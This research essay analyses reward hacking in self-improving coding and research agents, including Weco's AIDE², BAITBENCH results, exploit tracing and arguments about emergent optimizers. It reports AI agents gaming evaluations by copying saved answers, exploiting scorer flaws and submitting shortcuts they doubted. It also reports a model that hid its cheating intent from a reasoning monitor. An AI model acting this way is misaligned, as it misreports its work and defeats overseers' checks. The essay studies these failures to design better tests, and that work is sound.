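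The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent that uses Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly edits a program, sees a public score for each version, and chooses one to submit. In the outer loop, another agent, which uses Claude Opus 4.7, rewrites the research agent's code. The outer loop then grades the new research agent by how well its submissions score on hidden data, and keeps the rewrite only if its grade is higher than the best so far. The tasks cover machine learning, combinatorial optimization and harness design, and every agent has the same budget for each task.

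The main run lasted eight days and produced 100 agents, including the original. The outer loop accepted seven rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff developed over two years scored 0.749. The research agent never saw the hidden scores, but the outer-loop agent read every earlier agent's grade, so some of the increase probably comes from selection bias. Results on benchmarks not used in the search suggest that much of the improvement was real.

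Weco measured hacking with the kernel test mentioned earlier, which compares a kernel's speed in isolation with its speed inside a training program. The agent sees only the first speed. Four agents had 20 steps each, and Weco averaged the speeds over three runs for each of the 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program. A pair counted as hacking if the kernel was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but, during training, kept less than half of that speedup or crashed.

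| Agent | Hacking rate, percent | ALE-Bench score | MLE-bench percentile | FML-bench improvement, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 1,536 | 67.8 | 15.0 |
| After step 47 | 39 | 1,713 | 73.0 | 19.7 |
| After step 85 | 32 | 1,790 | 72.2 | 19.9 |
| Human-built | 39 | 1,511 | 70.8 | 19.6 |

The hacking rate fell as the agents became more capable, even though the outer search never selected for a lower rate. The cause of the decline is unknown.

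The outer loop selected on hidden scores. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had a better public score than the current best agent, so a loop that selected on public scores would have accepted them. This is the most direct evidence that the selection rule mattered. Not all of those rewrites necessarily gamed the public score, because both scores are noisy and some rewrites would do better on one and worse on the other by chance. Weco also did not run the same search with public scores to see whether hacking would rise.

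An instruction that the search added to every prompt for writing code could also explain the decline in AIDE². It reminded the model that a hidden test would decide the score and told it to prefer robust, general solutions. The effect of such instructions varies between models. The extra rule in *BAITBENCH* reduced GPT-5.4's hacking rate by 24 points, as much as the whole decline in AIDE², but the average reduction over seven agents was only 6 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8. Weco could test this explanation by adding the instruction to the original agent and removing it from the final one.

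The search also shortened the history in the model's prompts. The original agent included every earlier candidate, while the final agent used a short summary. If models imitate exploits they have seen, as in Vaid's experiments, a shorter history might reduce hacking too, but Weco did not test this. A third change, a rule against choosing candidates with lucky scores, can't be the cause, because it never altered a choice when Weco replayed it on the held-out runs.

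The final agent also repaired a broken scorer. One task's hidden scoring script crashed on all its test cases if any one of them failed, and a rewrite added a patch that prevented this. Weco notes that AIDE² fixed the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair could also raise the agent's grade, because one failure would no longer erase the other tests' results. Since the honest action was also the rewarded one, this episode doesn't show what the search would have done if the two had conflicted. The patch also suggests that the agent's code could affect how the hidden evaluation ran, and the same access could have allowed tampering.

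The hacking figures are too imprecise to support a ranking of the agents. The rates correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 pairs for the three AIDE² agents and 15 for the human-built one, so the final agent beat the human-built one by only three pairs. Weco reports hacking rates for only one lineage, although it completed two other runs. The comparison should also account for how many kernels each agent sped up in isolation, since only those can count as hacking. The researchers work for a company that develops such agents and has an interest in showing that self-improvement is safe. An independent group could address most of these limits by repeating the search several times and measuring hacking on more kernels.

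### Finding where an exploit first appeared

The record of a search can show which change introduced an exploit. An investigator can score the final version and each of its ancestors with both the original evaluator and an independent one. The exploit probably entered at the version where the original score rose but the independent score did not. Zhang and colleagues could trace the perfect score in the Darwin Gödel Machine to a single edit because they had kept the code of every version.

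Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, 2026) collected records detailed enough for this kind of investigation. The records cover 121 searches across four search programs, five language models and 16 tasks. Each search ran for 100 steps, but the chain of ancestors behind the best program had a median length of only 4 on programming contests and 6 on mathematical problems, so one person could read every edit in a typical chain.

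An exploit may also have appeared earlier in a branch that the search abandoned. About 30 percent of the code lines added during these searches were exact copies of lines that the search had deleted. An investigator should therefore look through the whole archive, including discarded candidates. Automatic tools can help with this. Gabor and colleagues found that a language-model judge was very good at detecting unambiguous reward hacking, and that held-out tests added little. NIST researchers checked every case their tool reported by hand, but NIST still warns that the tool may have missed others.

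Finding where an exploit first appeared doesn't explain why it appeared there. Pelleriti and colleagues developed a way to test whether improvements are reproducible. They restore the prompt behind a particular edit and have the same model, or a different one, write the edit again ten times. The same procedure could test exploits. If one model wrote the exploit in most replays and another never did, the choice of model would matter. If both wrote it often, something in the prompt or the search history would be leading them to it. If neither wrote it again, the original search may have found it only because it tried many candidates.

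Ten replays are too few to identify a rare exploit. If none of the ten contains it, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.5 percent would take about 600 replays without an exploit. An investigator would also have to replay the inner model separately, with the suspect edit in place, to learn how often it carries out the exploit.

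The search program may also matter. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored code from 30 contest searches on private tests and found that two of the four search programs overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems. On one contest, the search program OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public score. The difference looks like an effect of the search, but much of it could come from chance because there were so few searches per program.

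### When stated reasoning is good evidence

Language models often write down their reasoning, which can show how an exploit happened. This reasoning is most useful if it comes before the action, describes it specifically and matches the logs. In Wahi's field study, an agent opened a file of saved answers and then wrote that it would output the exact string. That is good evidence that the inner model knowingly copied the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model would have looked for the file under a different prompt, or how the search came to keep that prompt.

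A model's failure to mention an exploit is much weaker evidence of its role than an explicit mention. 茄子 reports that AISI could not catch all cheating by asking models about it or by reading their reasoning. In *BAITBENCH*, Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness of the shortcut in 47.1 percent of the runs that both judges classified as hacking. Those runs may have been ordinary overfitting, or the model may have used the shortcut without mentioning it.

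Models that mention a shortcut can describe it very differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut in 34.7 percent of its hacking runs but submitted the result anyway. A written doubt shows that the model noticed a problem, but it doesn't predict an honest submission.

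A stated reason can also be incomplete. Vaid's agents often explained that they copied a cheat because the system had accepted it. To test this, Vaid removed the sentence about how acceptance worked, and the number of agents that copied the cheat fell from 81 to 68 of 84. When Vaid instead removed the labels from the record, 74 of 84 copied it. Acceptance therefore had some influence, but most agents still copied the cheat when either cue was removed. Vaid suggests that the record also gave agents a working method, in the form of code that passed the faulty test. Vaid considers the label experiments stronger evidence than the written reasoning, because such reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behavior.

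Selection can make a model's stated reasoning less reliable. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and others in which a model was penalized during training when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. Under strong optimization, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention. An outer search could have a similar effect without changing any weights. If it rejected every version whose logged reasoning mentioned cheating, it would favor both versions that never cheated and versions that cheated without writing about it. Developers who want to use reasoning as evidence should therefore keep it out of the score.

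### An experiment that varies all three parts

Most available experiments change one part at a time, or change several parts without separating their effects. Toledo and colleagues changed the selection signal while keeping their agents the same, but counted competition medals rather than exploits. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* combined three models with five agent configurations, but the agents always optimized the visible score. AIDE² kept its models fixed and always selected on hidden scores.

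A more informative experiment would combine every proposer with every selection rule and every inner model. For example, it could use the following conditions.

| Part | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Proposer | Random edits from a fixed list; a language model that sees only scores; the same model with full logs |
| Selection rule | Random choice; visible score; hidden score from an independent evaluator |
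| Inner model | One that rarely cheats; one that often cheats |

This design has 18 combinations, so running 20 searches of 100 steps for each would take 360 searches. Each inner model would appear in 180 of them, so the standard error of the difference between the two models' overall exploit rates would be at most about 5 percentage points. For a comparison between two single combinations, the standard error could be as high as 16 points. The experiment could measure the average effect of each part fairly well, but it would need more searches to detect smaller interactions between them.

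The researchers would plant several known flaws in the evaluator. A leftover answer file would test the inner model, while the proposer alone could exploit a setting that makes the scoring easier. Selecting candidates at random would show how often exploits arise when the search doesn't favor them. If exploits were rare under random selection but common under selection by visible score, selecting by score would be amplifying them. If they were common under both rules with only one of the inner models, changing that model would be the more effective remedy.

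The experiment should also include independent sampling, in which the proposer writes many versions of the original pipeline without seeing earlier results and the search keeps the best one. This would separate the effect of selecting high-scoring versions from the effect of building on them. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) finds that independent sampling often matches evolutionary search with far fewer tokens, so the comparison should give both methods the same token budget.

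Weco could partly answer this question with the agents it already has, by comparing the rate of kernel hacking in the rejected rewrites that had better public scores with the rate in the rewrites that the outer loop accepted. A higher rate among the rejected rewrites would suggest that selecting on hidden scores had filtered out some of the hacking.

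## Emergent optimization or ordinary overfitting?

A program that tunes a pipeline by its score is an optimizer by design, but it is less clear whether the resulting pipeline is one too. The pipeline might only contain tricks that happened to score well, or it might itself work toward a high score. If someone repairs the evaluator, a stored trick stops raising the score, whereas a pipeline that optimized for its score would search for another.

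### Bounded services and a single score

In 2019, discussions of advanced AI often assumed a single agent with a long-term goal. Drexler argued that development would more naturally produce a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service might need to know a lot about history and engineering, but pursuing goals beyond the text it was given wouldn't help it translate. Since developing new services is also a service, the collection could eventually perform any task.

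Drexler gives several reasons why such a collection need not behave like one agent. Its members can compete or criticize one another's work, and there is no standard way to combine their goals. A component that always maps the same input to the same output can't negotiate with the others or adapt to their purposes. Strong optimization can also narrow what a system does. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because the extra seats would slow it down. This argument applies to AI services only if the task has clear limits and the score penalizes computing use and side effects.

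In a summary of Drexler's report, Rohin Shah objects that deep learning systems trained end to end tend to outperform systems assembled from separate parts. Developers therefore have a reason to tune all the parts together based on overall results, which could bring back a unified optimizer. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) describes a related dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. An outer search over a pipeline is a mild version of tuning the parts together, since they stay separate and people can read the prompts, but one score still shapes all the parts.

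Drexler discusses a similar problem with AI systems that give advice. Suppose honest advice is worth 10 units to a client who follows it, and 60 percent of clients do. Slanted advice is worth 8, but 95 percent follow it. If developers score the system by its average results, the honest version scores 6 and the slanted one 7.6, so the search favors persuasion. Drexler's remedy is to score advice by what it would achieve if the client followed it, which gives 10 for the honest version and 8 for the slanted one. This remedy doesn't carry over directly to a pipeline tuned against a language-model judge, because there the judge's acceptance is the score. Developers would need a separate measure of how much the accepted answers are worth.

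### What counts as an optimizer

One common definition of an agent, a system that maximizes expected utility, is too easy to satisfy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a system's choices are consistent in certain ways, it maximizes the expected value of some utility function. But Drexler points out that a system that never acts, or acts only once, meets these conditions. We would therefore learn little about a pipeline by proving that it is equivalent to some utility maximizer.

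Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two kinds of optimization. A selection process can try an option, see how good it is, discard it and try another. A control process has only one course of events to work with and keeps correcting it. Demski gives examples but no formal definition. In an example from *Control vs Selection*, a heat-seeking missile steers toward its target, which is control, while someone with a device that could teleport them anywhere and back could find the target by selection.

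An outer search is a selection process because it can always return to an earlier candidate. The finished pipeline can also optimize. In the document-review pipeline, the checker sends an answer back when a quotation doesn't appear in the contract, so the pipeline optimizes for accurate quotations rather than for the score.

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and keeps doing so after a disturbance. Suppose a search has added a preamble of stock legal terms to the review prompt because the judge rewards it. If someone deletes the preamble while the search is running, the search will probably restore it or find something else that scores as well, but if someone deletes it after the search has ended, it stays deleted. By Flint's definition,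 the search and the pipeline together are an optimizing system with high scores as its target, but the finished pipeline alone is not.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that rate highly on an objective the system itself represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does not search. Demski notes that this definition covers selection and excludes control. Hubinger and colleagues call an optimizer a mesa-optimizer when an outer process, such as training, produces it. Its objective may differ from the one the outer process used, so a pipeline could become an optimizer without pursuing the score used to optimize it.

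*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) proposes a test that uses only a system's behavior. The test applies Bayes' rule to calculate whether the system is more probably described as a device, which maps inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. The paper demonstrates the method on objects moving through a small grid.

For the pipeline with the preamble, suppose an investigator starts with a 10 percent probability for the agent description. On the original evaluator, both descriptions predict the preamble equally well, so even a thousand reviews leave the probability at 10 percent. To distinguish them, the investigator changes the evaluator in five different ways. For each change, the chance of a new exploit is 5 percent under the device description and 60 percent under the agent description. If new exploits appear in three of the five tests, the probability that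 the pipeline is an agent rises to about 97 percent. If none appears, it falls to about 0.15 percent.

These definitions can apply to the search loop, the finished pipeline or the inner model, and each would need different evidence.

| Candidate | Why it might be an optimizer | Evidence that it pursues the score |
|---|---|---|
| Search loop | It scores versions and keeps the best | Its design |
| Finished pipeline | It may contain retries, voting or a search of its own | After tuning stops, it finds new exploits more often than the starting pipeline does |
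| Inner model | It can plan and use tools within one case | It finds exploits in the starting pipeline too |

Drexler similarly separates the roles of the developers, the training system and the trained agent in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding what it does. The training system gives out rewards instead of seeking them. Drexler adds that designers can merge these roles into one.

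### The argument for emergence

The case for an emergent optimizer has the following steps:

1. The search finds exploits that nobody designed.
2. These exploits accumulate from round to round.
3. They concern the evaluator and not the task.
4. The pipeline as a whole therefore pursues the score.

Searches have found exploits that nobody designed. Feldt's evolved brake controllers caused a numerical overflow in the simulator, and one of GenProg's programs deleted the file that held the correct output. But a search can also find a prompt that nobody designed and that scores well only by luck, so the lack of a designer is weak evidence of emergent optimization rather than ordinary overfitting.

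The evidence that exploits accumulate is mixed. In the audit by Wang, Zhang and Shao, some suspicious early edits survived to the end of long runs, though false alarms make the audit's numbers unreliable. Many of the clearest exploits took only a step or two. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached its perfect score after two modifications, and in *SpecBench* a lookup table replaced a half-working compiler. AlphaEvolve's solutions to the puzzle about three guards built on one another, but only the last step used prompt injection. For the argument to work, each exploit should make the next one easier to find, and a set of unrelated exploits would be weaker evidence.

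The third step holds for only some kinds of gaming. Noise fitting depends on the sample of cases, and benchmark specialization depends on a pattern in the data. Evaluator exploitation and tampering depend on the evaluator, but the winning program may contain no information about it. The programs that slept forever scored well because the evaluator penalized processor use, but nothing in them referred to that penalty.

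Even if the first three steps were true, the conclusion would not follow. Krcah's simulated creatures are a counterexample. Nobody designed the tall poles that fell over headfirst. They evolved over generations, and they exploited the way the score measured a jump. But if Krcah had changed the score after evolution ended, the poles would have fallen in the same way. The argument also needs the premise that the finished pipeline would change its behavior to keep its score high.

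A search could produce a pipeline like that. Suppose it adds a step in which the inner model writes eight answers and a judge picks the best. If that judge resembles the evaluator, the finished pipeline selects for high scores on every new case, even after the outer search has ended. The pipeline would be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and it would have emerged from tuning if no person had planned the step. It could adapt to a repaired evaluator if both used the same updated judge.

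A search is more likely to select a general exploit-finder when it uses many different evaluators. Suppose a fixed trick adds 10 points under one evaluator. A component that inspects the evaluator and works out a trick gains the same 10 points four times in five, but always loses 2 points for the computation it uses, so it adds 6 points on average. With a single evaluator, the search would select the fixed trick. With five evaluators, each vulnerable to a different trick, one fixed trick adds an average of only 2 points, while the component still adds 6. The search could instead collect five tricks, but it would have to find each one. Varied evaluators are a sensible protection against specialization, but they could also reward this more general gaming if all of them are exploitable.

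Drexler's point about optimization as a constraint supports the first half of this calculation. When compute is scarce, selection should remove abilities that don't raise the score, and a general exploit-finder uses more compute than a single trick needs. Selection is less likely to remove the trick itself, because producing an empty list or a table of stored answers takes almost no compute.

### The deflationary argument

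The opposing argument treats gaming as a routine result of selection:

1. Selection on an imperfect measure always favors the measure's errors.
2. This happens even if there is no model inside the system.
3. The winning pipeline need not represent the score, or pursue it once the search stops.
4. Gaming is therefore ordinary overfitting.

The word "always" is too strong. An error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change their ranking, and a search can't exploit a flaw it never reaches. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and others on selecting among a model's outputs, in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then rise. A more accurate first step is that selection tends to favor errors that differ between the candidates it can reach.

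The second step has strong support. Random mutation found the exploits in GenProg, gradient descent led DARTS to networks made entirely of skip connections, and random search overtuned hyperparameters. None of these systems had a language model that could have planned the result.

The third step is true as stated. An outer search can select for long answers because a judge scores them higher, and neither the search nor the prompt it produces needs a concept of the judge. *Optimisation* describes how people often notice correctly that a social system works against them but overestimate how much of it anyone designed. A prompt that closely fits a judge's weaknesses can give the same false impression of intent.

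A pipeline may represent its score even when it doesn't need to. In AIDE², the outer search added a reminder about the hidden test to the final agent's prompts. That reminder may have reduced gaming, so a pipeline that represents its evaluator does not necessarily exploit it.

The conclusion also uses the word "overfitting" too broadly. In its usual statistical sense, overfitting means fitting features of the selection data that don't carry over to new data. That describes noise fitting well and specialization fairly well. But a judge that overrates stock legal terms will overrate them on new contracts too. In that case, the search has correctly maximized a score that measures the wrong thing, and the pipeline has not overfitted the sample. Someone can reject the idea of an emergent optimizer without calling every false gain overfitting. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because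 more test cases help only with noise.

### Observations that could settle the question

Scoring the candidates on more data exposes noise fitting, but it can't distinguish a stored trick from active pursuit of the score.

A better test is to repair the flaw and see whether a new exploit appears. The result depends on whether the outer search is still running. After Ofria changed the test environment for self-copying programs, evolution produced programs that passed the new test by luck. The search loop had adapted, but that is little evidence of what any one program would have done by itself. Wahi distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from co-adaptation, in which people revise the evaluator and the search responds to the revision. Ofria's experiment is a clear case of co-adaptation.

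To test the finished pipeline, experimenters would have to stop the search, freeze the pipeline's prompts and code, and clear any notes saved from earlier cases, since those notes could carry an exploit forward. This is fairly easy with language-model agents. Bertran and colleagues point out that, unlike a human researcher, a fresh agent has no information about earlier runs except what is in its prompt.

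The experimenters would then repair the old flaw and plant a new one that they know a capable pipeline could find, since a negative result would otherwise mean little. The pipeline must also have some way to learn about the evaluator, such as reading its code or seeing a score. A frozen prompt can't adapt to a new judge without information about it, whatever system the prompt belongs to.

Researchers should run the same test on the starting pipeline with the same inner model. If the model finds the new flaw as often in that pipeline as in the tuned one, tuning did not create the tendency to find it.

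| Which version exploits the new flaw? | Most likely optimizer |
|---|---|
| Only a version produced by restarting the search | The search loop |
| The starting and frozen pipelines, equally often | The inner model |
| The frozen pipeline, more often than the starting one | The finished pipeline, or an inner model whose tendency the tuning strengthened |

If the starting pipeline exploited the new flaw in 5 percent of cases and the tuned one in 15 percent, experimenters would need to test each on about 140 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

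A positive result in the last row would need a further test, because tuning might have added an instruction to read every file, which would expose more flaws without making the pipeline pursue any goal. Experimenters could plant two equally accessible shortcuts, one that raises the score and one that only makes the work easier. A pipeline that pursues its score should prefer the first, and its preference should reverse if the experimenters switch which shortcut the score rewards and tell the pipeline.

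### Applying the tests to four cases

The table applies these observations to one case of each kind of gaming. "Expected" marks predictions that follow from how the system works.

| Case | More data | Flaw repaired, search stopped | Most likely optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fitting: Hu and Tang's prompt loops | False gain falls from 13–20 points to 1–5 | No flaw to repair | Search loop |
| Specialization: AlphaEvolve's tiling programs | More perfect squares would not help (expected) | Program stays unreliable on other grid sizes | Search loop |
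| Exploitation: preamble of stock legal terms | Gain remains (expected) | Preamble remains but gain disappears (expected) | Search loop |
| Tampering: agents that copied saved answers | Gain remains if new answers are also saved (expected) | Score falls from 100 to 68.1 percent | Inner model |

Hu and Tang's loops show ordinary overfitting, and they are the easiest to classify because they produced a fixed instruction. An instruction that scored well by luck cannot change to repeat that luck on new cases.

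The finished tiling program did not adjust when Georgiev and colleagues tested it on grid sizes other than perfect squares. AlphaEvolve might have found a more general method if the researchers had added other sizes to the evaluator and restarted the search, but then the search loop would have adapted, not the finished program.

The preamble case is less certain because Wahi reports no test of the frozen prompt against a repaired judge. The prompt tells the inner model to begin with certain terms, so it should keep doing so after the judge stops rewarding them. The pipeline is unlikely to switch to another phrase that the new judge overrates, since nothing in the reported edit instructs the model to look for one. A simple test would be to rescore the same prompt with several judges, each altered to favor a different phrase.

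The copied answers are the best evidence of pursuit among the four cases. The agents in Wahi's field study found and copied them within a single case, so no outer search had to discover that file. But Wahi removed the file tools along with the saved results, which took away the agents' main means of finding another exploit. A more informative test would have left the tools in place and planted a different flaw. The case shows that an inner model can find an exploit by itself, but not that tuning gave the pipeline a lasting aim.

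### AIDE² after its outer loop stopped

The kernel experiment in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* comes closer to the required test. With no outer loop running, the final agent still hacked on 32 percent of the kernel tests. A finished pipeline can therefore produce new false gains without further search by the outer loop.

However, this result doesn't support emergence. The starting agent's rate was 55 percent, so the outer search did not create the tendency and may have weakened it. Both agents also run their own search, because their designers built them to improve code by its measured score. The starting agent always works on its highest-scoring candidate. The final agent chooses between five strategies for writing code, mostly according to how well each has scored so far. Both would be optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but this follows from the original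 design.

Weco also tested whether an improved agent, taken from about halfway through the main run, could do the outer loop's job of rewriting research agents. In three runs of 50 steps, the best grades averaged 0.780 at the end, compared with 0.782 when the human-built agent did the same job. Three runs are too few to rank the two agents, but they show that the improved agent can work toward scores as different as a kernel's measured speed and other agents' grades.

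The AIDE² agents pursue whatever score their operators give them, as intended. An emergent optimizer would pursue the score used to select it, even when its operators gave it a different one. In AIDE², that would be a research agent that was told to speed up a kernel but worked to raise its own hidden grade. Weco reports no such behavior. The rewrite that repaired a broken scorer doesn't count, because it came from the outer-loop agent, whose assigned job was to raise that grade.

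### The best reply on each side

People who worry about emergent optimization can object that developers seldom stop tuning permanently. They deploy a pipeline, collect failures, repair the evaluator and tune again. Under Flint's definition, that whole process is an optimizing system for as long as it continues, and its target is a high score. Someone who maintains the evaluator will see each repair lead to another exploit, and may not care whether the finished prompt pursues a goal between rounds of tuning.

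Drexler's distinction between tropisms and a will is the natural answer. A tropism is a general tendency that arises from many local incentives. For example, useful software tends to survive because people keep it, even if no part of it plans to survive. Economies and ecosystems have many such tendencies, and Drexler warns against treating them as proof of a single agent. A tuning process can likewise drift toward exploits without any plan to deceive its developers. Developers can stop the loop, hide the selection score or roll back a change, but only if they notice the problem, so they still need to watch for exploits.

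A second reply in favor of emergence is that researchers have mostly studied searches that were unlikely to produce it. The search records that Pelleriti and colleagues collected cover 100 steps each, and many experiments use one fixed evaluator. Under those conditions, a search can more easily store a trick than develop a general method for finding tricks. Evolution took far longer to produce agents from simpler systems, and Drexler cites this as a reason to take unintended agent-like behavior seriously. Longer searches over many flawed evaluators, with an inner model that can read the evaluators' code, would be a much harder test of the deflationary view.

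Skeptics can reply that even a positive result would need careful interpretation, because Gray Swan's tests show that inner models already cheat without any outer search. If a tuned pipeline finds a new exploit, the simplest explanation is that its model would have found it without the tuning. Comparing the tuned pipeline with the starting one tests this explanation, and a claim of emergence has little support without that comparison.

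But blaming the inner model doesn't fully restore the safety argument for bounded services. In a discussion of Drexler's report, Wei Dai imagines a service that only makes plans. If asked for a way to cure cancer, it could return a plan that involves deceiving people, even though the service has a limited task and stops when it is done. Shah replies that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan and not to the service, which might make them easier to inspect and correct. Exploits in pipelines can arise in the same way. For example, an instruction to search every folder can make a model's rare habit common, although neither the instruction nor the model contains a plan to raise the score. Testing each component separately could miss this, so developers would need to test the assembled pipeline even if it is not an optimizer.
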